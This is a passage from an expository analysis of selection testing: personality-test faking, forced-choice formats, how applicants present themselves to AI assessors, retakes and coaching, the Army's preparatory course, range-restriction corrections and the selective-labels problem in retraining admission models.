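Personality scores raise a different problem. When the Rangers collected them, a psychologist might consult a soldier's answers in an interview, but no score ruled anyone out by itself, so soldiers had only a modest reason to make themselves look better. If the regiment admitted people by Coombs's formula, every answer would affect their chances, and the formula's weights might no longer be right.

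Evidence from ordinary employment suggests that validity estimates from low-stakes testing would be too high for selection. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, pooled studies of job applicants and of people with little to gain from a good score. In matched samples, the average validity coefficient was .27 when the stakes were low and .12 when they were high. In a much larger set of unmatched studies, the averages were closer, at .17 and .13. Loy and colleagues attribute the lower validity to faking and advise organisations to treat low-stakes results as provisional.

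How much this would hurt a military selection model depends on how much the model relies on personality. In Coombs's data, conscientiousness was about as strong a predictor as push-ups. But in a much larger study, Deverill's *The Utility of Data Science Applied to Military Assessment and Selection*, psychological features were the weakest predictors and performance features were the strongest. The study analysed five years of records from an eight-week selection course for an elite unit, with 11,885 candidates and 89 performance, administrative and psychological features.

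Deverill tried ten types of model, and the best classified about 77 percent of candidates correctly. It was right for 68 percent of the candidates it predicted would get in and 86 percent of those it predicted would miss out. These figures imply that about 59 percent of all candidates missed out, so the model was roughly 18 percentage points more accurate than predicting that everyone would. *The Utility of Machine Learning Applied to Military Assessment and Selection* (Deverill, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a journal version of the work, presents it as a source of practical recommendations for the unit. If the psychological features add little accuracy, the unit could leave them out of its model, and candidates would then gain nothing by faking them.

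Motivation also predicted success among Ranger candidates, but answers to questions about it may be even easier to fake than answers on a personality test. Coombs proposes that recruiters use interviews or a few questions on a phone app to look early for motives such as wanting to deploy. Once applicants learned what recruiters were looking for, nearly all of them would probably say they wanted to deploy.

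### Tests that make people choose

A forced-choice test is one way to counter faking. On an ordinary questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I keep my equipment in order", and anyone can agree strongly with every flattering one. A forced-choice test pairs that statement with another attractive one, such as "I stay calm when plans change", and people have to choose which is more true of them, so they can't claim both.

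The US armed forces have a test of this kind, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), which the Army began trying out on applicants in 2009. It runs on a computer and chooses later pairs based on a person's earlier answers. Most pairs set two different traits against each other.

Forced choice seems to limit score inflation. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, a meta-analysis of studies with low and high stakes, puts the average inflation at 0.06, a very small effect. If that is 0.06 of a standard deviation, it would add 0.6 of a point to a scale like the Rangers' conscientiousness score and raise a soldier's predicted chance of success from 45 percent to about 46 percent.

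But an average across traits can hide faking on the traits that matter. Huber, Kuncel and their co-authors (2021) gave people either a subtle incentive or an explicit instruction to fake. The forced-choice format greatly reduced the rise in scores, but people also seemed to fake selectively on work-related traits. An applicant who has to give up one good quality to claim another will presumably keep the one he thinks the employer wants.

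Publishing the predictors could do the most harm to forced-choice tests, which work best when both statements in a pair look equally useful to the applicant. A soldier who has read that conscientious people finish the Ranger course can always choose the statement about keeping equipment tidy, and one who has read that open-minded people quit can avoid any statement about enjoying new ideas. Pairing statements that people in general find equally attractive doesn't help much if candidates know what a particular unit is looking for.

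Evidence on TAPAS is encouraging but limited. When the Air Force retested recruits during basic training, their scores correlated with bad behaviour at work about equally well whether they were told to answer honestly or to fake. But those recruits had already enlisted, and they were trying to look good in general rather than to match a published profile. *Navy Computerized Adaptive Personality Scales (NCAPS) and Self-Description Inventory (SDI) Wind Down* (Kantrowitz, Kingry and colleagues, 2019) reviewed TAPAS and two other military personality tests and reported some concerns about how valid their scales were in actual use.

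### Guessing what a computer wants

Applicants can change their answers without reading about the predictors. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, of how people present themselves when they think AI will assess them. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive for AI than for a human assessor, because they believed AI gives more weight to analytical ability.

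In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach to a task as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82) than those who expected a human. In another study with real stakes, 1,789 people ranked eight qualities by how well each described them, knowing that the result would decide whether they got into a pool of paid research participants. Those who expected an algorithm to judge them also ranked the analytical qualities higher.

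A third study included people who expected no assessment. They rated themselves 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected AI. People therefore exaggerated for both assessors, but more for AI. Goergen and colleagues then considered an employer who accepts only people who score above 6, and found that 27 percent of the participants would get the job if AI assessed them but not if a human did.

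The effect depends on what people believe about the assessor. It disappeared when the researchers asked participants to consider why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and it reversed when participants were asked to write down why an algorithm could focus on emotion and intuition. Telling people that AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

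None of these participants were military candidates, and the studies measured how people described themselves, not how they later performed. Still, the studies suggest that keeping a formula secret wouldn't keep answers honest, because people who don't know the rule will guess it. A wrong guess could hurt them. A Ranger candidate who thought a computer would score analytical people higher might present himself as a complex thinker. This would raise his openness score, and Coombs's formula would lower his predicted chance of graduating.

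### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured how well a predictor worked both before and after candidates learned about it. They show that fitness and some personality scores predicted success, that organisations and coaches pass such findings on, and that people change their answers when they have a reason to. It is not known whether the Ranger findings have changed what Ranger candidates do.

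The regiment could investigate this by applying the 2019 formula to its records of classes that started after the journal article appeared in January 2024, and checking whether soldiers with a given score still graduate as often. If people with high conscientiousness scores now graduate less often than the formula predicts, while those with high push-up scores graduate as often as before, faking would be a likely explanation. Non-verbal IQ is a useful comparison because candidates can't easily change it. If its link with graduation has also weakened, the course or the recruits have probably changed in some other way.

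Such a check would work better for fitness than for personality. In 2019 the correlation between push-ups and graduation was .30, and one year's intake of about 1,480 soldiers would be enough for the regiment to distinguish a fall to .20 from chance. The correlation for sociability was only .13, so even a fall to .05 could be due to chance. The regiment would also have to ask candidates what they had read, because a soldier who has never heard of the study can't have changed his answers because of it.

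## Do scores raised by coaching, retaking or changing school still predict success?

Pupils in Texas could raise their class rank by choosing a different high school. University applicants can raise their test scores by retaking the test, and US Army recruits can raise theirs by taking a three-week course. Any of these can get someone past a cutoff, whether the person has gamed the measure or improved.

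### Choosing an easier school

In 1998 Texas began guaranteeing every student who graduated in the top tenth of their high school class a place at any public university in the state. A court ruling had led to a ban on considering race in admissions, and legislators wanted the two most selective campuses, the University of Texas at Austin and Texas A&M, to remain open to students from disadvantaged schools.

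Class rank depends on a pupil's classmates as well as on the pupil. A pupil who would rank 15th out of 100 at a competitive school might rank 8th at a weaker one without having learned anything more.

*Jockeying for position* (Cullen, Long and Reback, 2013) examined whether families acted on this, using test records from all of the state's public schools. The study followed six year groups from 8th grade, at about age 14, to 10th grade, by which time most pupils had moved to high school. Three groups had made that move before the rule existed and three made it afterwards. For each high school, the researchers calculated the 8th-grade test score a pupil needed to be in the top tenth there. The threshold averaged the 88th percentile of the state but ranged from the 56th to the 99th.

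Test results across Texas were becoming more alike for other reasons, so a simple comparison of thresholds before and after 1998 would have been misleading. Cullen and colleagues therefore used each school's original threshold throughout. They compared pupils who had a wide range of thresholds nearby with equally able pupils from the same area who didn't. After the rule came in, the pupils with a choice went to schools with slightly lower thresholds, while the other pupils' choices hardly changed.

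In the last year group, 12,675 able pupils could have raised their chance of reaching the top tenth by at least 20 percentage points by choosing another nearby school in the same district. The researchers estimate that 1.1 percent of them, or about 140 pupils, did so because of the rule. Most of the others probably had no plans to apply to either campus. Among those likely to apply, the estimate is 5.2 percent. A 2011 draft by Cullen and colleagues put the figure as high as 25 percent, probably because the draft counted only pupils who would have applied and been rejected. The true figure may be higher than 5.2 percent, since families know more about a child's likely rank than test scores show, and some may have moved house before 8th grade.

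For many of these pupils, the strategic choice was to go to the local high school with their existing classmates. The rule made them 26 percentage points less likely to attend a magnet school, which draws pupils from a wide area. On average, the threshold at the school they chose was 19 percentile points lower.

A pupil who enters the top tenth of a class pushes another out. An estimated 20 percent of the white pupils who made a strategic choice of school displaced a Black or Hispanic pupil. Black and Hispanic pupils who made such a choice also tended to displace minority pupils, and on average they displaced no white pupils. Black pupils were the most likely to respond to the rule, with more than 9 percent of likely applicants who had a choice doing so. The net effect was still to put more white pupils in the guaranteed group, but the increase was tiny because there were only about 140 strategic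 choices a year.

Class rank didn't necessarily become a worse predictor as a result. Suppose a pupil at the state's 85th percentile chooses a school where the top tenth starts at the 73rd percentile over one where it starts at the 92nd. She takes the guaranteed place of a pupil at about the 73rd percentile, so the university may get a better-prepared student. Cullen and colleagues point out that if changing school took no money or effort, families would keep moving until the top tenth of every school came from the top tenth of the state. Class rank would then be an excellent guide to statewide achievement, but the rule would no longer help the disadvantaged schools.

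Moving to a weaker school doesn't make a pupil better prepared, and it may leave her worse prepared if she learns less there. Cullen and colleagues followed pupils only as far as 10th grade, so their study doesn't measure how they did at university.

### Keeping the lucky scores

Every test score includes some luck, such as which questions came up or how well the applicant slept. A university that accepts the best of several attempts keeps the good luck and ignores the bad. Some universities use an applicant's best complete attempt, which is called single-sitting scoring. Others use superscoring, which combines the best mathematics score with the best verbal score even if the applicant earned them on different days. (The US Air Force's rule for pilot applicants who retake the written test is similar.)

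Suppose an applicant's ability is worth 600 points in each section, and that luck adds or subtracts 30 points in each section, with equal probability, at every attempt. The applicant learns nothing between attempts. These are the expected totals:

| Number of attempts | Best single sitting | Superscore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,223 | 1,230 |
| 4 | 1,241 | 1,253 |

With two attempts, the chance of at least one lucky 630 in mathematics is three in four, so the expected best score is 615. The same is true of the verbal section, for an expected total of 1,230. After four attempts, this applicant can expect to outscore someone whose ability is worth 1,240 but who could afford only one attempt.

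A validity coefficient might not reveal the problem. Suppose a random half of applicants sit the test four times, the rest sit it once, and the university superscores everyone. With the amount of luck assumed in this example, final scores correlate with ability exactly as well as if everyone had sat once. Luck varies less among people who retake, and this cancels out the effect of the gap between them and everyone else. But the people who sat once are still 53 points behind on average, which matters a great deal near a cut score. If everyone sat four times, scores would be higher, fairer and more precise.

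In reality, people study between attempts, and the scoring rule may affect how much. Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, model this for applicants who can sit a test once or twice:

1. Each applicant turns study into marks at a personal rate for each subject, with diminishing returns. These rates are the ability that the university wants to identify but can't see.
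2. The applicant decides how much to study, sits the test and sees the scores, which include some luck.
3. The applicant retakes the test if the expected gain in the final score is worth the cost of the retake and any further study. Both costs are lower for richer people.
4. Anyone who retakes keeps the benefit of the earlier study, but has new luck.
5. The university applies its scoring rule and admits everyone above a cut score.

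Applicants plan ahead, so the chance of a retake affects how they prepare for the first attempt. If each extra hour of study is equally burdensome, they study less beforehand under superscoring, because a bad result in one section is easier to repair. An applicant who is lucky in mathematics on the first attempt can then spend all her remaining effort on the verbal section. Under single-sitting scoring, she would have to keep working on both, because she couldn't combine that mathematics score with a verbal score from another day. Superscoring can therefore raise final scores while reducing total study time.

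But superscoring can also bring in able people who would otherwise stay away. If each extra hour of study is more burdensome than the last, preparing for two subjects together is harder than preparing for them one at a time. Some able applicants with little time or money would take the test only if they could concentrate on one subject per attempt. According to Ling and colleagues, superscoring gives the university a more able class only if there are enough of these applicants to make up for the less able ones who get in partly by luck.

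Ling and colleagues simulated 10,000 students, using 2025 College Board data to set the numbers. Under superscoring, which combines a student's best section scores from different sittings, 95.3 percent of the richest fifth retook the test, compared with 47.4 percent of the poorest fifth. The university admitted the top 5 percent by score and missed 76 percent of the poorest students who were in the top 5 percent by ability. That figure was also 76 percent under single-sitting scoring, so the costs of studying and retaking seem to matter much more than how the university combines the scores, although Ling and colleagues blame superscoring.

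One remedy is to subtract the points that luck would add for a given number of attempts, which would be 30 for two attempts and 53 for four in the example above. In the simulation this reduced the share of qualified poor students missed from 76 to 52 percent. Averaging the best and worst attempts, with more weight on the best, reduced it to 64 percent. Only a separate adjustment for each wealth group brought it down to 16 percent, about the same as for everyone else. (The poorest fifth supplied only about 25 of the 500 students who belonged in the top 5 percent, so the difference between 76 and 52 percent is about six people.)

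The model doesn't include university grades, so it can't show whether a repeat score predicts them as well as a first score. The part of a gain that comes from study might help students pass their courses, but the part that comes from luck won't. People who retake the test may also be unusually persistent. A university could compare the grades of students who have the same final score but sat the test different numbers of times. If those who sat it once do better, the university should discount repeat scores.

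### Three weeks in an Army classroom

Coaching, or teaching people for a particular test, can give them knowledge, familiarity with the questions, or both. In July 2022, the US Army set up the Future Soldier Preparatory Course to deal with a recruiting shortage. The course coaches recruits with low scores full-time for the Army's entry test, so its results are a poor guide to what an evening class would do for a university applicant.

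The Armed Forces Qualification Test covers mathematics, vocabulary and reading, and ranks people by percentile. By law, recruits who score from 10 to 30 may make up no more than 4 percent of a year's enlistments without special approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses* (2026) explains that the academic track of the Army's course takes people who scored 21 to 30. They study for three weeks and retake the test, and those who reach 31 can go on to basic training. The others can repeat the course for up to 90 days, and the Army usually discharges those who still fall short. A fitness track takes recruits with too much body fat. In the 2024 fiscal year, the two tracks supplied about a quarter of the Army's new enlisted soldiers.

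The U.S. Army's *Fort Moore's Future Soldier Preparatory Course continues to expand opportunities* describes lessons in fractions, percentages, basic algebra, vocabulary and reading comprehension. The Army's *Future Soldier Preparatory Course now offers recruits opportunity to do both* reports that scores rose by an average of 18 points between August 2022 and May 2023, and that 95 percent of academic students moved up at least one test category. Army Times (2023) reported that the 18-point average gain came within the first two retakes.

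Some of these recruits would have reached 31 without any teaching. The Army chooses them because they scored low, and some of them had a bad day. Suppose they all start at the 25th percentile, and that scores from two sittings with no teaching in between correlate at .90. About 40 percent would then reach 31 on their first retest, and about two-thirds would reach it within three tries. Those who passed on the first retest would average about the 42nd percentile, a gain of 17 points. An average gain of 18 points is therefore weak evidence of learning if it includes only people who passed. The 95 percent figure is more convincing, since luck alone would probably have moved far fewer people up a category.

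Familiarity with the test could explain part of the remainder. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Army's Future Soldier Preparatory Course* (May 2025) criticised how the Army ran the retests. Ordinary applicants whose scores rise by 20 points or more must take a confirmation test, but trainees on the course don't have to. Their average gain was 18 points, so many of them would presumably have needed one. Army policy also requires six months between retests, yet some trainees waited as little as seven days.

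Until February 2024 the course used only one version of the test, and officials worried that trainees repeating the course might tell newcomers about it. Drill sergeants led study sessions and also supervised the test. These conditions make the gains harder to interpret, though they don't prove that anybody cheated. The Army replied that Defense Department rules don't limit how often serving soldiers can retest and don't require confirmation tests for them.

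### What happened to the graduates

Military.com obtained internal Army figures on attrition for *The Army Is Losing Nearly One-Quarter of Soldiers* (2025). Among soldiers who had not attended a preparatory course, 11.3 percent left during basic training. The figure was 15.3 percent for those from the academic track, 16 percent for those from the fitness track and 18.7 percent for those who had attended both. Within two years of enlisting, about 25 percent of preparatory course soldiers had left the Army, compared with 20 percent of the others. (In October 2025 the Army stopped letting recruits take both tracks.)

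The Army told Congress that course graduates finish basic training at rates "comparable" to those of other recruits, but did not define the word. Its personnel chief, Eifler (2026), testified that the course helps future soldiers meet the Army's standard without lowering it, and that it had helped more than 50,000 people since 2022. He gave no attrition figures in his written statement.

The higher attrition doesn't prove him wrong. Most other recruits probably had better scores than the academic track's graduates, even after the graduates had improved. If people with higher scores are less likely to leave, some difference in attrition is to be expected even when every point of improvement is real. A fairer comparison would take graduates who finished with a score of 35 and set them beside two other groups:

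- Recruits who scored 35 before enlisting and went straight to basic training. If the course builds as much ability as the scores suggest, its graduates should do about as well as these recruits.
- Recruits who scored about 25 and went to basic training without the course. If the course only gets people over the line, its graduates should do no better than these recruits.

The Army may have few recent recruits of the second kind, since it now sends most people with such scores to the course. During the Vietnam War, the US military took many low scorers under a programme called Project 100,000. The Congressional Research Service notes that they were less likely than their higher-scoring peers to complete training and more likely to leave early. But the military was different then, so those low scorers make a poor control group for today's recruits.

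The other comparison is feasible because more than 15,000 people joined the academic track between the 2022 and 2024 fiscal years. If it included 5,000 graduates and 5,000 direct entrants with similar scores, attrition of 12 percent in one group and 15 percent in the other would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

The comparison also depends on whether it includes people who don't finish the preparatory course. About 92 percent of academic students graduate from it. If 15.3 percent of those graduates then leave basic training, only 78 of every 100 people who start the course finish basic training, compared with 89 of every 100 who go there directly. The Army might still want those 78 soldiers, since most of them couldn't otherwise have enlisted, but it also has to pay to train the other 22.

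Early figures from a similar Navy course show how much the results can depend on when attrition is measured. Only 0.7 percent of its academic graduates failed to finish basic training, compared with 10 percent of regular recruits. But in the six months after basic training, 10.6 percent of the academic graduates left, compared with 0.6 percent of regular recruits. Over the whole period, the Navy lost about 11 percent of both groups, so looking at either period alone would have given a misleading picture of the course's success.

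Attrition may not be the best outcome to judge this test by, because the Defense Department uses scores to predict how easily recruits can learn and how well they will do their jobs. People also leave the Army for many reasons that better arithmetic skills wouldn't affect. The Congressional Research Service found no studies of how well course graduates perform in their jobs. The Army Research Institute is studying how many graduates leave during their first enlistment, but as of January 2026 it had given no public date for the results.

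### Which score to keep

To compare graduates of a preparatory course with direct entrants, an analyst needs each recruit's score before and after the course. The Defense Department told the services not to count recruits as low-scoring if they had raised their scores above 30 on the course. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's Calculation and Reporting of Future Servicemember Preparatory Course Graduates* (2025) reports that this reduced the low-scoring share of the Navy's recruits from 11.3 to 7.2 percent as of March 2025. The inspectors argued that the law required the services to use scores at enlistment. The department disagreed, and in December 2025 Congress changed the law to let the services leave out graduates who reach 31 in the fiscal year they enlist.

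That settled how to apply the quota, but not how to validate the test. A Senate committee had wanted the department to record and report both scores, but Congress left that requirement out of the final law. If a personnel file contains only the later score, a graduate who rose from 25 to 35 looks the same as somebody who scored 35 on the first attempt. If the graduates leave more often, an analyst could wrongly conclude that a score of 35 now predicts worse outcomes for everyone.

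### Did success rise with the score?

The Texas pupils who chose a weaker school raised their rank, but the higher rank probably doesn't predict success, because the move gave them no extra preparation for university. The universities didn't necessarily admit worse students as a result, since the pupils who lost their places may have been even less well prepared.

Repeat test scores should predict success to the extent that people learned something between attempts. The rest of the gain is luck, which the university can estimate if it knows how many times each applicant took the test. The Army's recruits had three weeks of lessons in the subjects on the test, so their gains are the most likely of the three to include real learning. But the published attrition figures compare them with recruits who mostly started with higher scores, so they can't show whether those gains made the recruits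 more likely to succeed as soldiers.

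## What can be learned when rejected applicants are never observed?

The Army has results for recruits who first scored too low and then took its preparatory course. Most selective courses have no results for the applicants they reject, such as the 800 whom the invented course turns away each year, so it is hard to judge even a test that works well.

### A good test can look weak because staff used it

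Suppose the written test correlates .50 with success among all 1,000 applicants, and the staff admit the 200 who did best on it. (Success here means a graded outcome, such as a final mark, because the formulas below are only approximate for a yes-or-no outcome like graduation.) Among those 200, the correlation is about .26 because their test scores differ little (this is called range restriction), while their motivation, health and luck vary as much as before.

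The size of the fall depends on u, the standard deviation of scores among the people admitted divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, taking the top fifth gives a u of .47. With R for the correlation among all applicants and r for the correlation among those admitted,

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

The standard correction runs this backwards:

R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

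Putting in .26 for r and .47 for u gives .50 again.

An analyst who skips the correction may discard the better of two tests. Suppose applicants also take a second test, which the staff ignore. It is unrelated to the first and correlates .30 with success among all applicants. Among the 200, that correlation is .33, because nobody selected on the second test and success now varies a little less. The second test looks better, so the analyst switches to it. The next year its correlation falls to .15 and the first test's rises to .52, so the analyst switches back. The switching could continue for as long as applicants take both tests, because the test in use always looks worse than the other.

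Selection distorts regression weights less than it distorts correlations. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) note in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that selecting directly on a predictor leaves its regression coefficient unbiased. If ten more points on the written test go with four more marks among all applicants, they also go with four more marks among the 200. So a course that refits a weighted sum to its own graduates may get roughly the right weights, even as the sum's validity coefficient falls sharply.

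Both the correction and the stable slope assume that the same straight line continues below the cut score, where there are no outcomes to check it against. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 200 people, an observed correlation of .26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .13 to .39, which becomes a range of about .26 to .67 after correction.

Corrections can also change which predictor looks best. In the study by Trent and Aguilar, the Air Force's full pilot score correlated .33 with daily flying grades in primary training, and the written test that forms part of it correlated .31. After correction, the full score correlated .37 and the written test .47. The Air Force also screens applicants on the written test separately, with a minimum score of 25, which may be one reason the correction raised that test's correlation more. The correction had a smaller effect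 on the written test's correlation with finishing the course, which rose from .37 to .40.

### How far to correct

Psychologists agree on the formula for correcting for unobserved rejected applicants, but they disagree about when to use it. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of decades of research estimated the validity of general cognitive ability for predicting job performance at .51. Sackett and colleagues reassessed the evidence in 2022 and lowered the estimate to .31.

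Sackett and colleagues objected to how reviewers estimated u, the ratio of a test's standard deviation among the people hired to its standard deviation among all applicants. Reviewers usually knew u for only a few studies and applied the average to the rest. Those few were mostly studies of applicants, in which the employer had often used the test to decide whom to hire. But about 80 percent of studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had generally chosen them in some other way. If an employer hires the top fifth of applicants on an interview that correlates .50 with a test, u for the test is about .90, and the correlation needs little correction. Sackett and colleagues recommended leaving a correlation uncorrected unless there is a sound basis for estimating u.

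The choice of u noticeably changes the corrected correlation. Hunter used .67 for a large set of government studies. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, arrive at .86 for the same studies, using a later reanalysis and a further adjustment. By the standard formula, an observed correlation of .25 becomes .36 when u is .67 and .29 when u is .86.

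Oh and colleagues replied that missing information about restriction doesn't mean there was none. They put the average u for cognitive tests at about .70. They would estimate the spread among applicants from national figures, reduced somewhat because people who apply for the same job resemble one another. They also quoted a 1984 review which found that studies of applicants and of existing employees give similar correlations. Sackett and colleagues then quoted the rest of the sentence, where the review reports that both give higher correlations than studies in which the employer used the test to select. The review's average correlations for cognitive tests were .34 for existing employees, .30 for applicants hired without the test and .26 for applicants hired with it.

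Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, agree that there has been overcorrection but attribute it to using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the 2022 ranking compares corrected figures for some predictors with uncorrected figures for others, so a difference between two predictors may come from the correction alone. That seems a fair criticism of the ranking, though it doesn't show that the old estimate of .51 was right. Several of the critics also published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

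Much of this dispute matters less to people running a demanding course than to reviewers, who rely on other people's studies that seldom include records of who applied. Course staff who keep rejected applicants' scores can calculate u themselves. They also have more reason than most employers to correct for range restriction, because they have usually selected on the test they want to check. Sackett and colleagues accept that this makes large restriction plausible in military training studies. They still regard cognitive ability as the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, and they have revised the estimates for job performance but not those for training.

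Knowing u isn't quite enough, because staff rarely select on just one test. When they select on a sum of several measures, the restriction on each measure is indirect, and the simple formula no longer fits. Le and Schmidt (2006) cite evidence that the formula can seriously underestimate validity in such cases.

### The trade-offs that admission creates

Selecting on a sum of traits also changes how those traits correlate. Suppose running speed and written scores are unrelated among applicants, and the staff weight them equally and admit the top fifth. A slow runner then needs an excellent written score to get in, and vice versa. Among those admitted, faster runners therefore tend to have lower written scores, with a correlation of about −.64. Even if the two had correlated +.30 among applicants, the correlation among those admitted would be about −.42.

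This bears on one of the largest studies of who gets through a demanding course. In *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, Duckworth and colleagues (2019) followed 11,258 cadets who entered the US Military Academy at West Point over a decade. They took measures of each cadet's cognitive ability, physical ability and grit (persistence towards long-term goals) from before training began, and compared them with the cadets' grades, whether they completed the initiation course in their first summer, and whether they graduated in four years.

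Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of academic and military grades, but grit and physical ability better predicted who would complete initiation. Penn Almanac's *Predicting success* reports that both also played a greater role in graduation than cognitive ability did.

West Point cadets with higher cognitive ability tended to be less fit and less gritty, but this doesn't show that the same is true of the academy's applicants or of young people in general. The academy ranks candidates on a composite that gives most weight to academic record and less to leadership and fitness, so a candidate with weaker academic results needs stronger leadership or fitness scores to be admitted. Grit isn't in the composite, but persistent people probably do better on the parts that reward years of sport or leadership.

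By the same logic, fitness and grit would be negatively correlated among cadets if the academy selected heavily on both. *The relationship between grit, resilience and physical activity*, a systematic review, lists another study of West Point cadets in which grit correlated +.09 with a physical score. But that score came partly from fitness tests and sport at the academy, so grittier cadets may have earned higher scores after they arrived.

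Admission could also have affected which traits seemed to matter for graduation. Suppose academic ability and fitness are unrelated among applicants, and each correlates .40 with success. If the academy gives academic ability twice the weight and admits the top fifth, academic ability correlates about .05 with success among admitted cadets, and fitness about .26. The trait given more weight in selection therefore looks nearly useless. If the academy responded by ignoring test scores, it would start admitting people with lower scores than almost any of its previous cadets, and might find that they were less likely to succeed.

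These invented numbers don't show that this happened at West Point. Restricting the range of cognitive ability should lower its correlation with every outcome, yet it still predicted grades better than anything else. So there is good reason to believe that ability matters more for grades than for staying at West Point. It is less certain that grit matters more than ability for graduation, at least when choosing among applicants.

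Putting both traits into one regression would solve the problem in the invented case, because the regression gives them equal weight even among the people admitted. But this works only if the analyst has data on everything the selectors used, and a board impressed by a letter of recommendation may have recorded only its decision.

### Comparing strict and lenient boards

When outcomes are known only for the people who were admitted, computer scientists say the data have selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named and analysed this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They wanted to know whether a model would make better decisions than human decision-makers, whose choices determine which outcomes are observed and may rest on information the model lacks.

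Their method, contraction, takes advantage of the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose two admissions boards each receive 500 files at random. The strict board admits 100 people, and 50 of them graduate. The lenient board admits 250. An analyst would then:

1. Take the 250 people whom the lenient board admitted, since their outcomes are known.
2. Remove those with the lowest model scores until 100 remain, which is the strict board's number.
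3. Count the graduates among the 100 and compare them with the strict board's 50.

If 65 of them graduated, the model would have outperformed the strict board at the same admission rate, and the comparison would not require guessing how any rejected applicant would have done.

The comparison provides no results for the 250 people whom even the lenient board rejected. It is exact only if that board admitted all of the model's top 100. It also requires several decision-makers with comparable files, and a regiment may have only one board.

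A more familiar approach is to reweight the records, giving more weight to admitted people who resemble the rejected ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains why this often fails, even when the records contain everything the selectors knew. If the staff never admit anyone without a flying licence, the records contain no unlicensed graduates or dropouts to reweight. The paper proposes adding artificial outcomes where experts consistently agree, such as assuming that applicants whom every board rejects would have failed. This is reasonable if the experts have good grounds for agreeing, but if they share an error, the added outcomes will repeat it.

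Researchers are still working on this question. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

### Retraining on the people who got in

Correcting one year's correlation is already hard, and a course that retrains its model has a further problem because it uses each year's records to decide who will be in the next year's. Valdrighi and colleagues extended the theory of performative prediction to data with selective labels. The usual convergence theorem assumes that the analyst sees outcomes for the whole population that a model produces, and they showed that retraining can go badly wrong when some of those outcomes are missing.

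Their two-group example is the one with the flying licences, in which everybody would graduate but only 100 of 1,000 applicants hold a licence. The size of the error is worth working out. The model turns its weight, θ, into a predicted chance of graduating, which is 1/(1 + e^−θ) for licence holders and 1/(1 + e^θ) for everyone else. It pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the chance it gave to what actually happened. Since everyone would graduate, the average penalty over all applicants is

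0.1 × log(1 + e^−θ) + 0.9 × log(1 + e^θ)

This rises with θ, so the best permitted weight is zero, where every applicant gets a 50 percent chance and the penalty is 0.69. But at any weight above zero, only licence holders get in, so the records contain only the first logarithm, which falls as θ rises. Retraining once therefore moves the weight to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model gives licence holders a 95 percent chance and everyone else 5 percent. Its penalty is 0.05 in the records and 2.75 in reality, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

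Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses rejected applicants' features, which are all the staff know about them. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of success. The method then fits the model to the real outcomes of admitted applicants and, for rejected applicants, to something close to the worst outcome within those limits. This prevents a model from scoring well by making confident predictions about people whose outcomes were never observed.

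In the licence example, an analyst who knows nothing would set the limits at 0 and 100 percent. The worst-case method then gives a weight of about 0.1, which is far closer to zero than to 3. Licence holders get a 53 percent chance and the others 47 percent. But 47 percent is still below the cut, so the staff go on rejecting the same 900 people and never see that they were wrong. (Nearly right predictions can leave every decision unchanged.)

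Better limits would help. Suppose the staff have good reason to believe that a licence can't change anyone's chance of graduating by more than 30 percentage points. Since all the licence holders graduate, at least 70 percent of the others must be able to graduate too. The method then sets the weight to exactly zero, and everyone gets in.

The method is guaranteed to stay within a certain distance of the model that retraining would have reached with full information, though it generally isn't guaranteed to find that model exactly. If retraining with full information would halve the distance to the stable model each round, the final error is at most twice the largest error that the missing outcomes could cause in one round. This one-round error is smaller when the limits are narrow and when the course rejects fewer people.

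The researchers tested the method on a simulated lender over 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. It came closer to the full-information model than any alternative they tested, including retraining on accepted applicants alone. Reusing records from earlier versions of the model without accounting for the missing outcomes hardly helped. As the lender accumulated results, the average gap between the limits for rejected applicants fell to about 8 percentage points.

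The lender could narrow the limits because it knew how sharply the chance of success can change between similar applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues say that results from accepted people alone can't establish this when a fixed cut decides who gets in. In one version of the experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A course that has never admitted anyone below its cut has no such group, so its figure of 30 percentage points would be a guess.

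### When low scorers got in anyway

Organisations sometimes admit people below their standard by mistake. From 1976 to 1980, the US military used a faulty table to convert marks on its enlistment test into percentiles, and the table made weak applicants look average. More than 300,000 people joined who would not have qualified on correct scores. Around half of the Army's new recruits in 1980 had marks that, correctly converted, fell between the 10th and 30th percentiles.

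This misnorming was a serious failure for recruiting policy, but it produced unusually good evidence. The same error applied to everyone with a given raw score, so recruiters had not picked out the promising ones. Analysts could later convert the raw scores correctly and see how low scorers had done. In *Military Performance of Low Aptitude Recruits* (1987), Ramsberger and Means found that most recruits admitted by mistake served adequately, though on average they did somewhat worse than those who had qualified.

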